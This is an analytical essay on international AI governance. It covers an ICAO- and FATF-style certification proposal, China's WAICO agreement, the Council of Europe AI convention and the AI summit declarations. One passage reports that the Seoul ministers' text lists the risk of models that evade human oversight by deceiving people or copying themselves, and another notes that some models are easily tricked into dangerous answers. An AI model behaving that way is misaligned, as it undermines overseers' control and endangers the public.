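The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 members, sets minimum safety standards and audits how well each state oversees its airlines. It publishes the results but cannot ground an aircraft; national regulators impose the penalties. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) separately assesses foreign regulators and can bar a country's airlines from the United States if its regulator falls short of ICAO standards. China and the European Union have related policies, so any country whose airlines want to fly to the largest markets has a reason to comply.

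ICAO also helps states that fail its audits. After its 2016 audit of Kyrgyzstan, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went there to train staff, and other countries donated courses. The IAIO could do the same for a government that wanted to regulate AI but had nobody qualified to do it.

Trager and colleagues note that the world had 41 civil aviation accidents in 1944, when governments founded ICAO, and 23 in 2019, although passenger numbers had grown many thousandfold. Better engines, radar and training account for much of this improvement, so the figures don't show how much ICAO's audits achieved. Aviation is also easier to police than AI, because an aircraft needs a country's permission to land there, while people can download a model without it. A government that neglects air safety endangers its own passengers, whereas much of the harm from a badly regulated AI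 developer may fall on other countries.

### What studies of treaties found

Trager and colleagues also cite *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022), which reviewed attempts to measure whether treaties work. Hoffman wrote for Democracy Without Borders that the project took ten years and searched 24,096 records to find 224 quantitative evaluations. The team combined the results of the 82 better studies. Treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved their aims, but those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, maritime affairs and security mostly did not.

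Hoffman and colleagues found signs that successful treaties work more through socialisation, in which governments adopt one another's norms, than through slower legal processes. Self-interest probably matters too. A trade agreement gives each government something it wants, which its partners can withdraw if it cheats. A human rights treaty mainly protects a government's own citizens, so other states lose little when that government violates it.

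Enforcement mechanisms were the only feature negotiators can choose that showed potential to improve treaties in the weaker fields. In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman likewise advise policymakers that enforcement "could" make such treaties more effective. Their caution is sensible, because governments may accept enforcement clauses mainly in treaties they already intend to keep.

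The review only partly supports tying AI rules to trade, though Trager and colleagues cite it for that purpose. The successful treaties were about trade and finance, while the IAIO would be a safety agreement that uses trade as a penalty. That makes it more like the environmental and security treaties, most of which disappointed. Maritime treaties are also in the weaker group, although shipping is one of the IAIO's models. The finding on enforcement applies better to AI. An agreement would probably change little without a penalty and has a better chance of working with one, at least against countries the penalty can hurt.

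### How these systems treat great powers

In 2016 the FATF gave the United States its lowest grade, non-compliant, on identifying the real owners of companies. Criminals could hide money behind American shell companies because most U.S. states did not ask who owned them. The United States still stayed off the grey list. The FATF's rules plausibly explain this, since a country normally faces review only if it has many key failings, and the United States did well on many other points.

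Congress passed a law in 2021 that required companies to report their owners, and the FATF raised the US grade to "largely compliant" in 2024. A year later the Treasury exempted American companies from the requirement. The threat of a bad grade apparently helped produce the reform but did not stop a new administration from abandoning most of it.

The IMF paper's table of countries the FATF listed between 2000 and 2017 does not include the United States, China, Britain or France. Economic size explains this better than FATF membership, because Argentina, Greece and Turkey were all members when they were listed. A bank in Frankfurt can give up its customers in a small economy, but it can hardly do without dollars.

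Russia is the exception among the permanent members of the Security Council. It was on an earlier version of the list from June 2000 to October 2002, and it joined the FATF in 2003 after tightening its laws. The prospect of membership gave it a reason to comply.

In February 2023, a year after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the FATF suspended Russia's membership. It did so because members said the war violated the organisation's principles, not because Russia had failed an audit. Russia could no longer take part in decisions but still had to meet the standards. Ukraine had asked the FATF to blacklist Russia, but it did not do so at the time. Members can ask for a country to be put under special review, but this requires a consensus, so one friendly government can block it. The economic punishment came from sanctions that Western governments imposed separately.

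A case from aviation is more encouraging. After a second Boeing 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, China grounded the model within a day and the European Union followed, while the FAA still considered it safe. The FAA grounded it on the third day. Foreign regulators were willing to overrule the United States about one aircraft, when the danger was obvious and airlines had other planes to fly. An IAIO audit would require them to go further and declare the whole American system unsafe.

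### If the United States failed

The United States would fail the standard that Trager and colleagues sketch today, because it does not require a licence for large training runs. President Trump's order of June 2026 explicitly rules out such a requirement.

Members would then have to stop buying from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which make the strongest public models. Hospitals, banks and software companies that had built their systems on those models would need replacements within months, and the best alternatives are often Chinese. Under the strong version of the plan, a member that kept buying American AI would lose its own certificate.

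Members could, in theory, do more damage by withholding chips. If the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan stopped supplying the United States, its AI industry would soon run short of new hardware. However, Taiwan and South Korea depend on the United States for their defence. The United States would also keep its existing computing power, and could retaliate by cutting members off from chip designs and models as quickly as it restricted Anthropic's models in June.

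The IAIO's board would therefore be under great pressure not to fail the United States. It could extend the deadline, as the FATF sometimes does, or accept voluntary commitments in place of licences. But once the board had relaxed the standard for one country, others would ask for the same treatment. Some plans for coalitions of middle powers depend on the hope that trade pressure could work even against the United States if enough countries acted together.

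### If China failed

A chip ban would hurt China less than its dependence on foreign technology suggests, because American export controls already impose most of such a ban. Chinese developers would lose some customers under an import ban, but many of their models are free to download, and member countries could not recall copies already in use.

Certification might achieve more with China if passing an audit reopened the market for advanced chips. China would then have a strong reason to license its largest training runs and let the IAIO examine its regulators. The United States would have to give up using chips to hold China back, which it shows no sign of doing. O'Keefe argues that the plan would be seriously weakened if China built its own chip industry while still outside it, so the offer loses value the longer the United States waits.

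### Why weaker states might accept it

A certification system that spared both great powers would fall mainly on countries that build little advanced AI. The FATF's grey list of February 2021 included Barbados, Burkina Faso and Cambodia but no major economy, and governments like these would have reason to expect similar treatment from an AI list. Trager and colleagues would give them board seats and low-cost help with inspections. O'Keefe would go further by letting the countries that receive benefits take the lead in defining them. This might win these countries' consent, but only if rich members keep their promises. O'Keefe admits that the Global South has found earlier nuclear programmes disappointing.

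The system could still be useful in countries such as Malaysia. If the United States and China ever regulated their own developers strictly, some companies would look for a country with looser rules and plenty of data centres. A country that risked losing its chip supply would have good reason to turn those companies away.

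## The World AI Cooperation Organization founded by China

The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), founded by China, asks far less of its members than a certification system, which would use the threat of lost trade to make countries regulate AI. WAICO aims to help its members obtain and use AI, and to bring their rules and technical standards closer together. Any state may apply. By November 2026 it had 38 founding members, but only China was known to have ratified the founding agreement, which needs three ratifications to take effect.

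### From proposal to agreement

In its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, China asked governments to respect each state's sovereignty over how it uses AI and to treat AI as a public good under the UN. On 26 July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a permanent organization in a speech at the annual World AI Conference in Shanghai. The government also published a thirteen-point Global AI Governance Action Plan, whose principles include sovereignty, development, safety and open cooperation. Foreign ministry official Ma Zhaoxu said the body would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*.

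President Xi Jinping proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization to Asian and Pacific leaders in November 2025, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it in Shanghai. Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026) reports that official representatives of 102 countries and international organizations attended that week's conference, which means that many of the governments present did not sign.

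Eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July. The table follows the list in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* by SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standard-setting.

| Region | Signed on 16 July | Signed on 30–31 July |
|---|---|---|
| Asia, with Russia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
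| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Republic of the Congo, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
| Latin America, Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |
| Europe | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia |

The list names 37 of the 38 founding members that China counted in November. It does not include India or any G7 or European Union country. A Chinese government-linked centre cited by SESEC estimates that the 37 cover nearly half the world's population and territory. The population figure seems too high, since the 37 have about two-fifths of the world's people, and China accounts for more than 40 percent of that total. They have at most a quarter of the combined capacity of the largest AI supercomputers, and most of that is China's.

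China's legislature approved the agreement on 6 November in a one-sentence decision. China was the first member to approve it, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026), and no other member appears to have followed by early December. Xi had announced in July that WAICO was established, but under the agreement its Council cannot take binding votes until two more members ratify.

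### What the agreement provides

Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law in Greece, reviews the agreement article by article. WAICO deals only with civilian AI, and none of its functions limits what a government or company may build. Its functions are to match countries that need AI with suppliers, train people, coordinate national strategies and technical standards, encourage open-source development, and work with the UN and other bodies.

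The agreement creates a Council to make decisions and a Secretariat to carry them out. The Council elects its chair at a yearly meeting, taking fair geographical representation into account. It may also set up further bodies. The Council tries to decide by consensus. If that fails, a proposal passes with two-thirds of the members present and voting, provided at least two-thirds of all members attend.

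China therefore has no veto. If all 38 founders ratified and voted, a decision would need 26 votes, and any 13 members could block it. If only 26 attended, the minimum allowed, 18 votes would be enough, which is less than half the membership. China could be outvoted, which cannot happen to it in the Security Council or on the two-member council in MIRI's draft treaty.

The voting rules are less reassuring at the start, when the organization has three members. Two make a quorum, and both must agree if both vote. One vote in favour could be enough, as Magliveras warns, but only if the other state abstained. China and two partners could adopt the rules of procedure and the financial regulations before most signatories had a vote. The others could change these later, but only by consensus or with a two-thirds majority.

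Each member will pay a yearly contribution. The Council will set the scale using the system of the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for international mail, which has ten classes of payer and a special class for the least developed countries. The Council may also consider what a country can afford. WAICO can earn money from its projects and accept contributions from companies, individuals, international organizations and outside governments. The Council must approve these outside contributions, which may not distort the organization's purposes. WAICO does not appear to have published a budget or the amounts members will owe.

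A member can leave on at least a year's notice but must still pay what it owes. Magliveras describes no procedure for settling disputes between members and no penalty for ignoring a Council decision. It is also unclear whether the Council's decisions on AI rules would bind anyone. Magliveras thinks WAICO could issue legally binding principles without negotiating a new treaty. But its functions under the agreement are mostly to promote, align and coordinate, so members could reasonably argue that they had agreed to nothing stronger.

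Membership is open to every state regardless of its politics or AI laws, but the Council must approve each application. The Council may also admit non-members and intergovernmental organizations as observers. Taiwan has almost no chance of joining because China does not recognize it as a state.

### How an open organization can favour its host

The agreement gives China no special vote but puts the headquarters in Shanghai. The Secretariat will probably prepare meetings and draft documents, as secretariats usually do. SESEC reported that WAICO was still settling its leadership, and no rules on hiring appear to be public. If much of the staff came from Chinese ministries and universities, China could influence a proposal before any other member saw it. A host country also controls who enters. In 2025, the United States refused visas to Palestinian officials who wanted to attend the UN in New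 York. China could likewise refuse visas to delegates unless a headquarters agreement prevented it.

China has also promised money and services that do not depend on WAICO's budget. According to Caixin Global, it will offer developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, open AI cooperation centres with groups such as the African Union, and deploy an AI weather-warning system in 30 countries. If all the training places went to WAICO's other 37 members, they would get an average of about 27 each per year, which could matter to a ministry with only a handful of AI specialists. China is making these offers itself, so it can presumably decide who benefits without asking the Council.

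China's AI models may be a stronger source of influence. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 just before the conference. Users can download and adapt it, and it costs much less to run than the leading American models, according to Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026). Alibaba's Qwen models have nearly a billion downloads. In *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a collection of comments from CEIAS, a Slovak institute that studies Asia, Veronika Blablová suggests that Chinese norms might spread more through such models and the infrastructure around them than through official documents.

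Suppose Zambia's health ministry builds a patient-records system on Qwen and sends its engineers to Shanghai, where they learn to test the system with Chinese tools. When a WAICO working group later proposes those tests as a common standard, Zambia has a good practical reason to vote with China even without any pressure, because any other standard would mean retraining its staff.

This is an inference about how influence could work. Nothing in the agreement requires a member to use Chinese technology, and a downloaded model gives its user some independence. Zambia could alter the model or keep running it after a quarrel with Beijing, whereas Anthropic's foreign customers lost Fable 5 at short notice in June. Zambia would still depend on China for newer versions, however, and Chatham House cites a *Financial Times* report that Chinese agencies have discussed with Alibaba and other developers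 whether to let foreigners keep downloading their models. Another contributor to the CEIAS collection, the economist Alicia García Herrero, doubts that free models can earn Chinese companies enough to pay for the AI race. If they cannot, the companies may have to start charging for the free models that now attract WAICO's members.

### A study of fifteen AI institutions

A month before the signing, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, compared the planned organization with fourteen other institutions and documents on AI. They gave each a score of 0, 0.5 or 1 for how strongly it emphasised various principles, and combined five of these scores in an index:

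orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

An institution with zero for human rights and full marks for everything else would therefore score 3 − 1 = +2. Guey and colleagues also rated how open each institution's membership is, from 0 for a closed club to 1 for one open to all states. A third score counts how many of five features an institution has: a published charter, a permanent office, its own budget, voting rules and a settled list of members. The table shows seven of the fifteen cases.

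| | Orientation | Openness of membership | Formal machinery |
|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO, as proposed | +2.0 | 1.00 | 1 |
| BRICS statement on AI | +2.0 | 0.40 | 1 |
| China's 2023 initiative | +1.5 | 1.00 | 1 |
| UNESCO recommendation on AI ethics | +1.0 | 1.00 | 3 |
| UN Global Dialogue and scientific panel | 0.0 | 1.00 | 3 |
| Council of Europe AI convention | −1.5 | 0.40 | 4 |
| EU AI Act | −2.0 | 0.33 | 5 |

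WAICO and the Council of Europe convention, a treaty on AI and human rights, are 3.5 points apart on a scale from −2 to +3. Guey and colleagues conclude that WAICO would be the first standing organization that is open to all states and emphasizes sovereignty and development. Only China's 2023 initiative, a declaration, shares that position.

WAICO clearly differs from the Council of Europe, but whether it has no institutional neighbour depends on how close another institution must be to count as one. UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, is open to all states, has a positive score and receives the highest rating for attention to the development gap. Guey and colleagues place it nearer the centre because it also stresses human rights. The index leans positive because it adds three principles and subtracts two, so an institution that gave all five full emphasis would score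 +1.

Guey and colleagues also coded WAICO from its founding statement, while several of the others had a negotiated legal text. A government can easily endorse sovereignty, development and safety together in a speech, and discovers the conflicts between them only when it negotiates obligations. Four of the five researchers work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and the fifth is in Rio de Janeiro. Their affiliations do not make the scores wrong, and the team published its data so that others could check the scores. But no second team has yet tested whether it would score the same documents the same way, and a team from outside China would be the obvious choice.

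WAICO's score of one out of five for formal machinery is out of date. The organization now has a signed charter, voting rules and a list of founding members, and its agreement provides for a secretariat and a budget. It would score five if written provisions were enough. A stricter count would be about three, because the secretariat has no announced leadership and the budget has no published figures.

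Guey and colleagues predicted that mainly developing countries would join, that membership would carry no political condition, and that there would be little overlap with the Global Partnership on AI, a group of mostly rich countries with shared democratic values. So far, the signing has borne out all three predictions. Brazil, Senegal and Serbia belong to both organizations, but few others do. The predictions were fairly easy to make, since China had already said whom it wanted to attract and that anyone could join.

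### China's case and the members' reasons

China presents WAICO as a supplement to the UN that gives poorer countries a larger voice. Xi described it as an answer to "the call of the Global South", according to Daily News' *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). He also warned against a "new historical injustice in AI", meaning countries without the technology could fall further behind.

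None of the eight Western and like-minded institutions in Guey and colleagues' sample made closing the gap between rich and poor countries a central aim. Governments' submissions to the UN's Global Dialogue put capacity-building first. WAICO offers these governments a permanent organization devoted to capacity-building, in which they have the same vote as China.

Members have mostly given practical reasons for joining. Kazakhstan's president offered to host a WAICO office for Central Asia and proposed a "digital bridge" with China. Cambodia's prime minister asked for better access to advanced models and computing power. Ethiopia's innovation ministry said membership would strengthen its technology partnerships (Addamah, 2026, *Ethiopia Joins World AI Cooperation Organization as Founding Member*). None of them seems to have joined to restrain advanced AI.

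American policy may have helped China recruit members. Blablová argues that changing US rules on foreign access to Anthropic's models might make China look like the steadier partner. The countries that signed did not have to break with the West. Brazil and Kenya, for instance, were France's guests at the G7 summit a month earlier, and membership of WAICO has few drawbacks for them while they wait to see which side offers more.

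Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing. Guterres praised China's open-source models and called for common standards on model testing and liability, grounded in international law. His attendance gave WAICO publicity and some respectability, and made it harder to dismiss as a purely Chinese project.

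WAICO is an independent organization. Guterres's presence at the signing did not make the UN a member or give WAICO legal status at the UN. To become a UN specialised agency, as UNESCO is, WAICO would need an agreement with the UN's Economic and Social Council and the approval of the General Assembly. Under its own agreement, WAICO commits only to follow the purposes of the UN Charter and to support the UN's work on AI.

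### Thin rules, Chinese influence and a rival bloc

WAICO's main weakness as a way of governing advanced AI is that it has no rules yet, and its founders have not said they want strict ones. Suppose the Council adopted a guideline on reporting serious AI accidents, and Kenya accused China of hiding one. China would have one vote out of 38, so the others could pass a critical decision despite its objection. But no inspectors would visit the laboratory, and China could ignore the decision.

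Kenya would also have trouble finding 25 other governments willing to vote with it, because many members would be using Chinese models or sending staff to China for training. If China left in protest, WAICO would lose its host and its largest economy, so the threat of withdrawal could protect China almost as well as a veto. The United States would not be affected, because it is not a member.

Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, which campaigns for free expression, raises a different concern in the CEIAS collection. Caster argues that China uses the language of sovereignty to justify state control of information, and that WAICO can make this approach look normal by training officials and setting standards. Its members could then promote the approach in more influential bodies, including the UN, even if WAICO never replaced those bodies. The agreement commits members to "ethical and trustworthy"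 AI but leaves each government plenty of room to decide what that means.

Caster's prediction has a plausible mechanism but little evidence so far, because the Council has not adopted any standards. Blablová is more sceptical of WAICO's importance and thinks it may mostly repackage AI projects that China already runs with individual countries. On this view, WAICO would give China a wider set of partners and support at the UN. Guey and colleagues are more sympathetic but reach a similar conclusion, describing WAICO as "a caucus with an address".

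That caucus could become a bloc, depending partly on who joins next. Western governments could join or become observers, and members can belong to other groups. But a Chinese official told Chatham House privately that Beijing expects most new members to come from the Global South. A Chinese research institute has also contrasted WAICO with the American approach of export controls and exclusive groups, according to PolicyCN's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai*. The American supply-chain group Pax Silica lends support to that contrast.

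A Western government could test China's openness by applying for observer status. This would risk lending WAICO some prestige, but the government would see draft standards earlier and could object before they spread. Blablová sees safety testing as one area where outsiders might welcome WAICO's success. Some leading Chinese models are easier to trick into giving dangerous answers than their Western counterparts, and WAICO could encourage better testing before more countries come to rely on them.

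## The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is for states committed to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, whereas China's organization is open to states with any political system. The convention opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024 as the first binding international treaty on AI. The United States, which had helped write it, signed that day. More than two years later, only the European Union appears to have ratified it, and it is not in force.

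### Who negotiated

The Council of Europe is a human rights organization with 46 member states, founded in 1949. It is separate from the European Union, though all 27 EU countries are members of the Council. Its best-known treaty, the European Convention on Human Rights, allows people to take governments to a court in Strasbourg. Countries outside Europe have joined some of its other treaties, including a 2001 one on cybercrime.

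A committee of all the Council of Europe's member states began work on the AI treaty in 2022. Eleven other states took part as observers, without a vote: the United States, Canada, Mexico, Argentina, Costa Rica, Peru, Uruguay, Australia, Israel, Japan and the Holy See. In its explanatory report on the treaty, the Council of Europe (2024) describes them as sharing its values and aims. China, India and Russia did not take part. The Council had expelled Russia in 2022 over the invasion of Ukraine.

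The United States nevertheless dominated the talks together with the European Commission, according to Hoxtell's *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2025), a history based partly on seven interviews. The United States had this influence without a vote because the other states badly wanted its signature. Governments admitted 68 observers from civil society and industry but kept them out of the group that drafted the text. In *The CoE Convention on AI, Human Rights, Democracy*, a critical commentary, CAIDP objects that non-member states sat in that group and cites a press report that the American delegation opposed publishing the first draft.

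### What a party must do

The Council of Europe's treaty (2024) requires each party to apply its rules to AI used by public authorities and by companies acting on their behalf. If such a system significantly affects someone's human rights, that person must be able to complain to an authority and to learn enough about the system to contest a decision. Each party must also assess and reduce the risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, consider whether to ban any uses, and appoint an independent body to check its compliance.

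These duties leave governments plenty of freedom. Most of the articles require a party to "adopt or maintain" measures, so a government can keep its existing laws if they are adequate. According to the explanatory report, non-binding guidance also counts as a measure, and the treaty creates no new human rights. The treaty sets no limits on computing power or a model's capabilities.

Much of what worries governments about advanced AI falls outside the treaty. It does not cover national defence. A party need not apply it to activities that protect national security, on the understanding that these activities respect international law and democratic institutions. Research on systems that are not yet available for use is also exempt, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

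Each party must also address the risks created by private companies that do not work for the government, but it can choose between applying the treaty's main chapters to these companies and taking "other appropriate measures". It must declare its choice by the time it ratifies. The explanatory report says that the duty is binding but that voluntary measures can satisfy it.

The parties will meet in a Conference of the Parties, which can recommend how to interpret the treaty and consider changes to it. No great power gets a special position. The Conference must agree on its rules of procedure by consensus within a year after the treaty enters into force. Each party must report to the Conference within two years of joining and periodically after that.

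Every party has a veto over two decisions. An amendment takes effect only when every party has accepted it, and a state that did not take part in the negotiations can join only if every party consents. If the United States ratified, it could therefore keep China out, as could a party as small as Andorra. Amendments also need the approval of the Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers, where the United States has no seat.

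### Who wanted the exemptions

The hardest dispute was over whether the convention should cover private companies. The first draft, from January 2023, treated public and private AI alike, according to *Council of Europe Draft Convention on AI, Human Rights, Democracy*, an academic commentary. American negotiators said from the start that they could accept binding rules only for government use. The Biden administration could direct federal agencies and set terms for their contractors, but Congress had not passed a general AI law for everyone else.

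The talks stalled in January 2024 over whether the treaty should cover private companies. Akin Gump's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024) reports that the United States, Canada, Israel, Japan and the United Kingdom threatened not to sign if it did. The European Commission wanted companies covered unless a government opted out. The final text lets governments choose whether to apply the treaty's rules to companies, as the United States wanted. As a concession to the Commission, it also requires them to address the risks from private companies' use of AI and to declare how they will do so.

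The national security exemption came mainly from Europe. EU governments regard national security as their own responsibility and had insisted on a similar exemption in the EU's AI Act, so the Commission had no mandate to include the subject in the convention. Hoxtell found that American officials argued for including it, because a government like China's would then have to accept limits on its security services before it could join. This account rests on interviews with one government negotiator and one civil society representative.

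Other passages also became weaker in the last months of negotiations. The table compares the final text with a draft that the Council of Europe (2023) published in December 2023, when negotiators still disagreed about much of it.

| | December 2023 draft | Final text | Who wanted this result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private companies | Options ranging from full coverage to "appropriate steps" | Each party chooses its measures | The United States, Canada, Israel, Japan and the UK |
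| National security | Several versions of an exemption | A party need not apply the treaty | EU governments |
| National defence | Outside the treaty | Outside the treaty | Already in the first draft |
| Banning harmful uses | Parties create a way to do it | Parties assess whether they need to | Unclear |
| Whistleblowers | Parties protect them | No article | Unclear |
| EU voting power | One vote for each EU country that is a party | No rule | Unclear |

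The missing voting rule could matter to the United States, since a bloc of up to 27 votes would have great influence in the Conference, but there is no sign that Washington asked for its removal. The lack of a court does not look like a late concession either, because the December draft already left disputes to negotiation.

### Signatures and ratifications

The Dutch Treaty Database listed 21 signatories to the *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* in late October 2026. Fifteen are members of the Council of Europe, including Norway, Switzerland, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. The others are the EU, Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. Six of the eleven observer states in the negotiations, among them Australia and Mexico, had not signed.

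The EU ratified the convention on 15 May 2026. The European Parliament had consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). No other signatory had ratified by late October.

To enter into force, the treaty needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. The EU's ratification counts towards the five but not the three, because the EU is not a member state. The treaty then enters into force at least three months after the fifth ratification. Even if four more signatories had ratified in the last days of October, the treaty could not have entered into force before February 2027. For now, nobody has to apply it, although companies in the EU must already follow the AI Act, which the EU will use to meet its obligations under the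 treaty.

The United States has not ratified the treaty, and the database records no withdrawal of its signature. President Trump rescinded the Biden executive order that had guided the American negotiators, and in September 2026 he rejected international AI governance altogether. Hoxtell judged in November 2025 that ratification under Trump was "highly unlikely", and nothing since then suggests otherwise.

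### A model built for the Pentagon

Even if the treaty is in force and the United States has ratified it, it does not cover a frontier model that a private American company trains under contract for the Pentagon to use in planning air strikes. The treaty normally covers companies acting for a public authority, but it excludes matters of national defence, so the training, the testing and the strikes all fall outside it.

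Suppose an American intelligence agency then licenses the model to search intercepted phone calls. This use falls under the national security exemption, which covers the company's staff as well as the agency's. The United States would still have to respect other human rights law that binds it, but it would have no obligations to the other parties under this treaty's main chapters.

Then the Department of Veterans Affairs uses the same model to decide disability claims. The explanatory report says that the treaty covers dual-use systems when they serve purposes other than national security, so it applies in full here. If the model helps to reject a veteran's claim, the veteran must be able to learn enough to challenge the decision and must have somewhere to complain. The government must also have assessed the risks and, where appropriate, tested the system before using it.

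Finally, the company sells the model to the public. The United States would probably choose "other appropriate measures" for private companies, and could cite the voluntary commitments that AI developers signed at the White House in September. But if a Norwegian bank bought the model to assess loans, Norway would have to apply the treaty's main chapters to the bank, because it declared when it signed that it would apply them to private companies. The treaty could therefore affect an American company more through its foreign customers than through its own government.

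The strictest duties would thus apply to the disability claims, while the model's training and military use would face the weakest duties or none. A government could also apply the national security exemption too broadly. The explanatory report says the exemption covers an activity only to the extent that it relates to national security, but no outside judge would decide whether a particular use qualified.

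If the United States ignored the veterans' complaints, Norway could raise the matter at the Conference of the Parties, which could make recommendations and help the two governments negotiate but could not impose fines or trade restrictions. The Conference can restrict a party's participation only after a broader break with the Council of Europe, such as expulsion for serious human rights violations. The United States could also leave the treaty on three months' notice, whereas MIRI's draft and the agreement founding China's organization each require a year.

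European governments would face a little more pressure. Hoxtell expects national judges, and indirectly the European Court of Human Rights, to draw on the treaty when they apply existing human rights law. The European Court has no authority over the United States.

### What the concessions bought

The convention's defenders wanted to include as many countries as possible. Thomas Schneider, who chaired the negotiations, told ANSA (2024) that the treaty "provides a bridge for global cooperation". Germany, France and several other EU members also preferred broad participation to an ambitious text that few would join. They gave up little at home, because the EU's AI Act would regulate companies there anyway.

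A weak treaty can also grow stronger. Parties may change their declarations at any time, and the explanatory report expects governments that begin with softer measures on companies to develop those measures. The parties could add agreements on particular subjects. The 2001 cybercrime convention gives some grounds for patience, since the United States signed it that year but did not ratify it until 2006.

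Critics thought this concession went too far. ARTICLE 19's *EU AI convention must not contain rights carve outs* warned during the final months of talks that leaving out private companies would give them a "blank check". A committee of PACE, the Council of Europe's own parliamentary assembly, regretted that the draft did not cover public and private actors equally. The companies' behaviour supports the critics. Hoxtell reports that companies attended far fewer of the negotiating committee's full meetings after the July 2023 draft, once they could see that the treaty would burden them little.

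On the evidence so far, the critics are right about the United States. The other governments softened the treaty to keep the country in, but its signature obliges it to do very little. The concession may still prove useful with Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom, which also wanted it and could ratify without the United States. But none of the three had ratified by late October, and every party can choose the softer option, as Ukraine already has. The negotiators could have limited the damage by making that option expire after a few years, so that a government would have to renew it publicly.

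Few governments from Africa, Asia or Latin America helped to write the treaty, and countries that had no part in the negotiations have less reason to accept it as a global standard. Guey and colleagues class it as "values-gated". Hoxtell reports that Brazil, Cameroon, Chile, Ecuador, Ghana and South Korea have nonetheless expressed interest in becoming observers in the Council of Europe's AI work.

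Excluded great powers can also promote their own treaties. Russia never joined the cybercrime convention and instead promoted a UN cybercrime treaty, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024. On AI, China has already founded its own organization, and Georgia has signed both that organization's founding agreement and the Council of Europe's convention.

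## The AI summits and the network of safety institutes

Unlike the Council of Europe, which left China out of its talks and produced a binding treaty, the hosts of the international AI summits have tried to include both China and the United States and have produced only declarations. Governments have held four summits: at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, Seoul in May 2024, Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026. The series has no charter or fixed membership. Each host invites the guests and leads the drafting, and each government decides whether to sign. There is no vote, and a government faces no penalty for ignoring what it signed.

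The Seoul summit led to a smaller body, a network of government institutes that study how to test advanced AI. Its members include the United States but not China.

| Summit | Signatories of the main text | United States | China | Uses of "risk" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Signed | Signed | 18 |
| Seoul, 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | Signed | Did not sign | 4 |
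| Paris, 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | Did not sign | Signed | 1 |
| New Delhi, 2026 | 87 countries, the EU and a UN fund | Signed | Signed | 0 |

The last column counts "risk", "risks" and "risk-based" in each text. This measure is crude because the texts differ in length, but the promises diminished in much the same way.

### Bletchley Park and Seoul

Britain capped the first summit at 100 people from about 30 countries, according to *France’s AI Action Summit*, by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), the participants warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberate or accidental, from the most capable models. They promised to build a shared scientific understanding of the dangers and to develop safety policies,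 which could differ by country. Each government could therefore regulate as much or as little as it liked, which made it easy for both the United States and China to sign. Russia did not participate.

Six months later in Seoul, governments adopted two main texts, both reproduced in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Leaders of ten countries, most of them American allies, signed the first along with the EU. The next day ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed the second. China attended the ministers' session, according to Asia Business Daily, but signed neither text.

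China does not appear to have given a public reason for not signing the ministers' text. That text omits the leaders' promise to "protect and promote democratic values", which China would have found hard to accept, and India, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia all signed it. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI policy, adds only that China did not rule out taking part in future.

The ministers' text is the most specific any of the summits has produced. It describes severe risks, such as a model that could help terrorists make chemical or biological weapons, or one that could "evade human oversight" by deceiving people or copying itself. The ministers planned to identify thresholds at which such risks would become severe, and hoped to have proposals before the Paris summit.

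### Paris and New Delhi

France invited more than a thousand participants from over 100 countries and shifted the focus from safety to adoption and investment. The statement published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) begins its list of priorities with "promoting AI accessibility to reduce digital divides". The only risk it mentions is to "information integrity". It omits the thresholds that ministers had promised nine months earlier, and governments do not appear to have agreed on any since.

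China signed the declaration at the Paris summit, but the United States and Britain refused. The United States reportedly disliked its emphasis on multilateralism, diversity and the environment. Vice President JD Vance told the delegates that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off", as the BBC reported in *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. Britain complained that the text was too vague about global governance and did not address the harder questions about national security. It denied following the United States. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI policy, found it hard to see exactly what the British government disagreed with.

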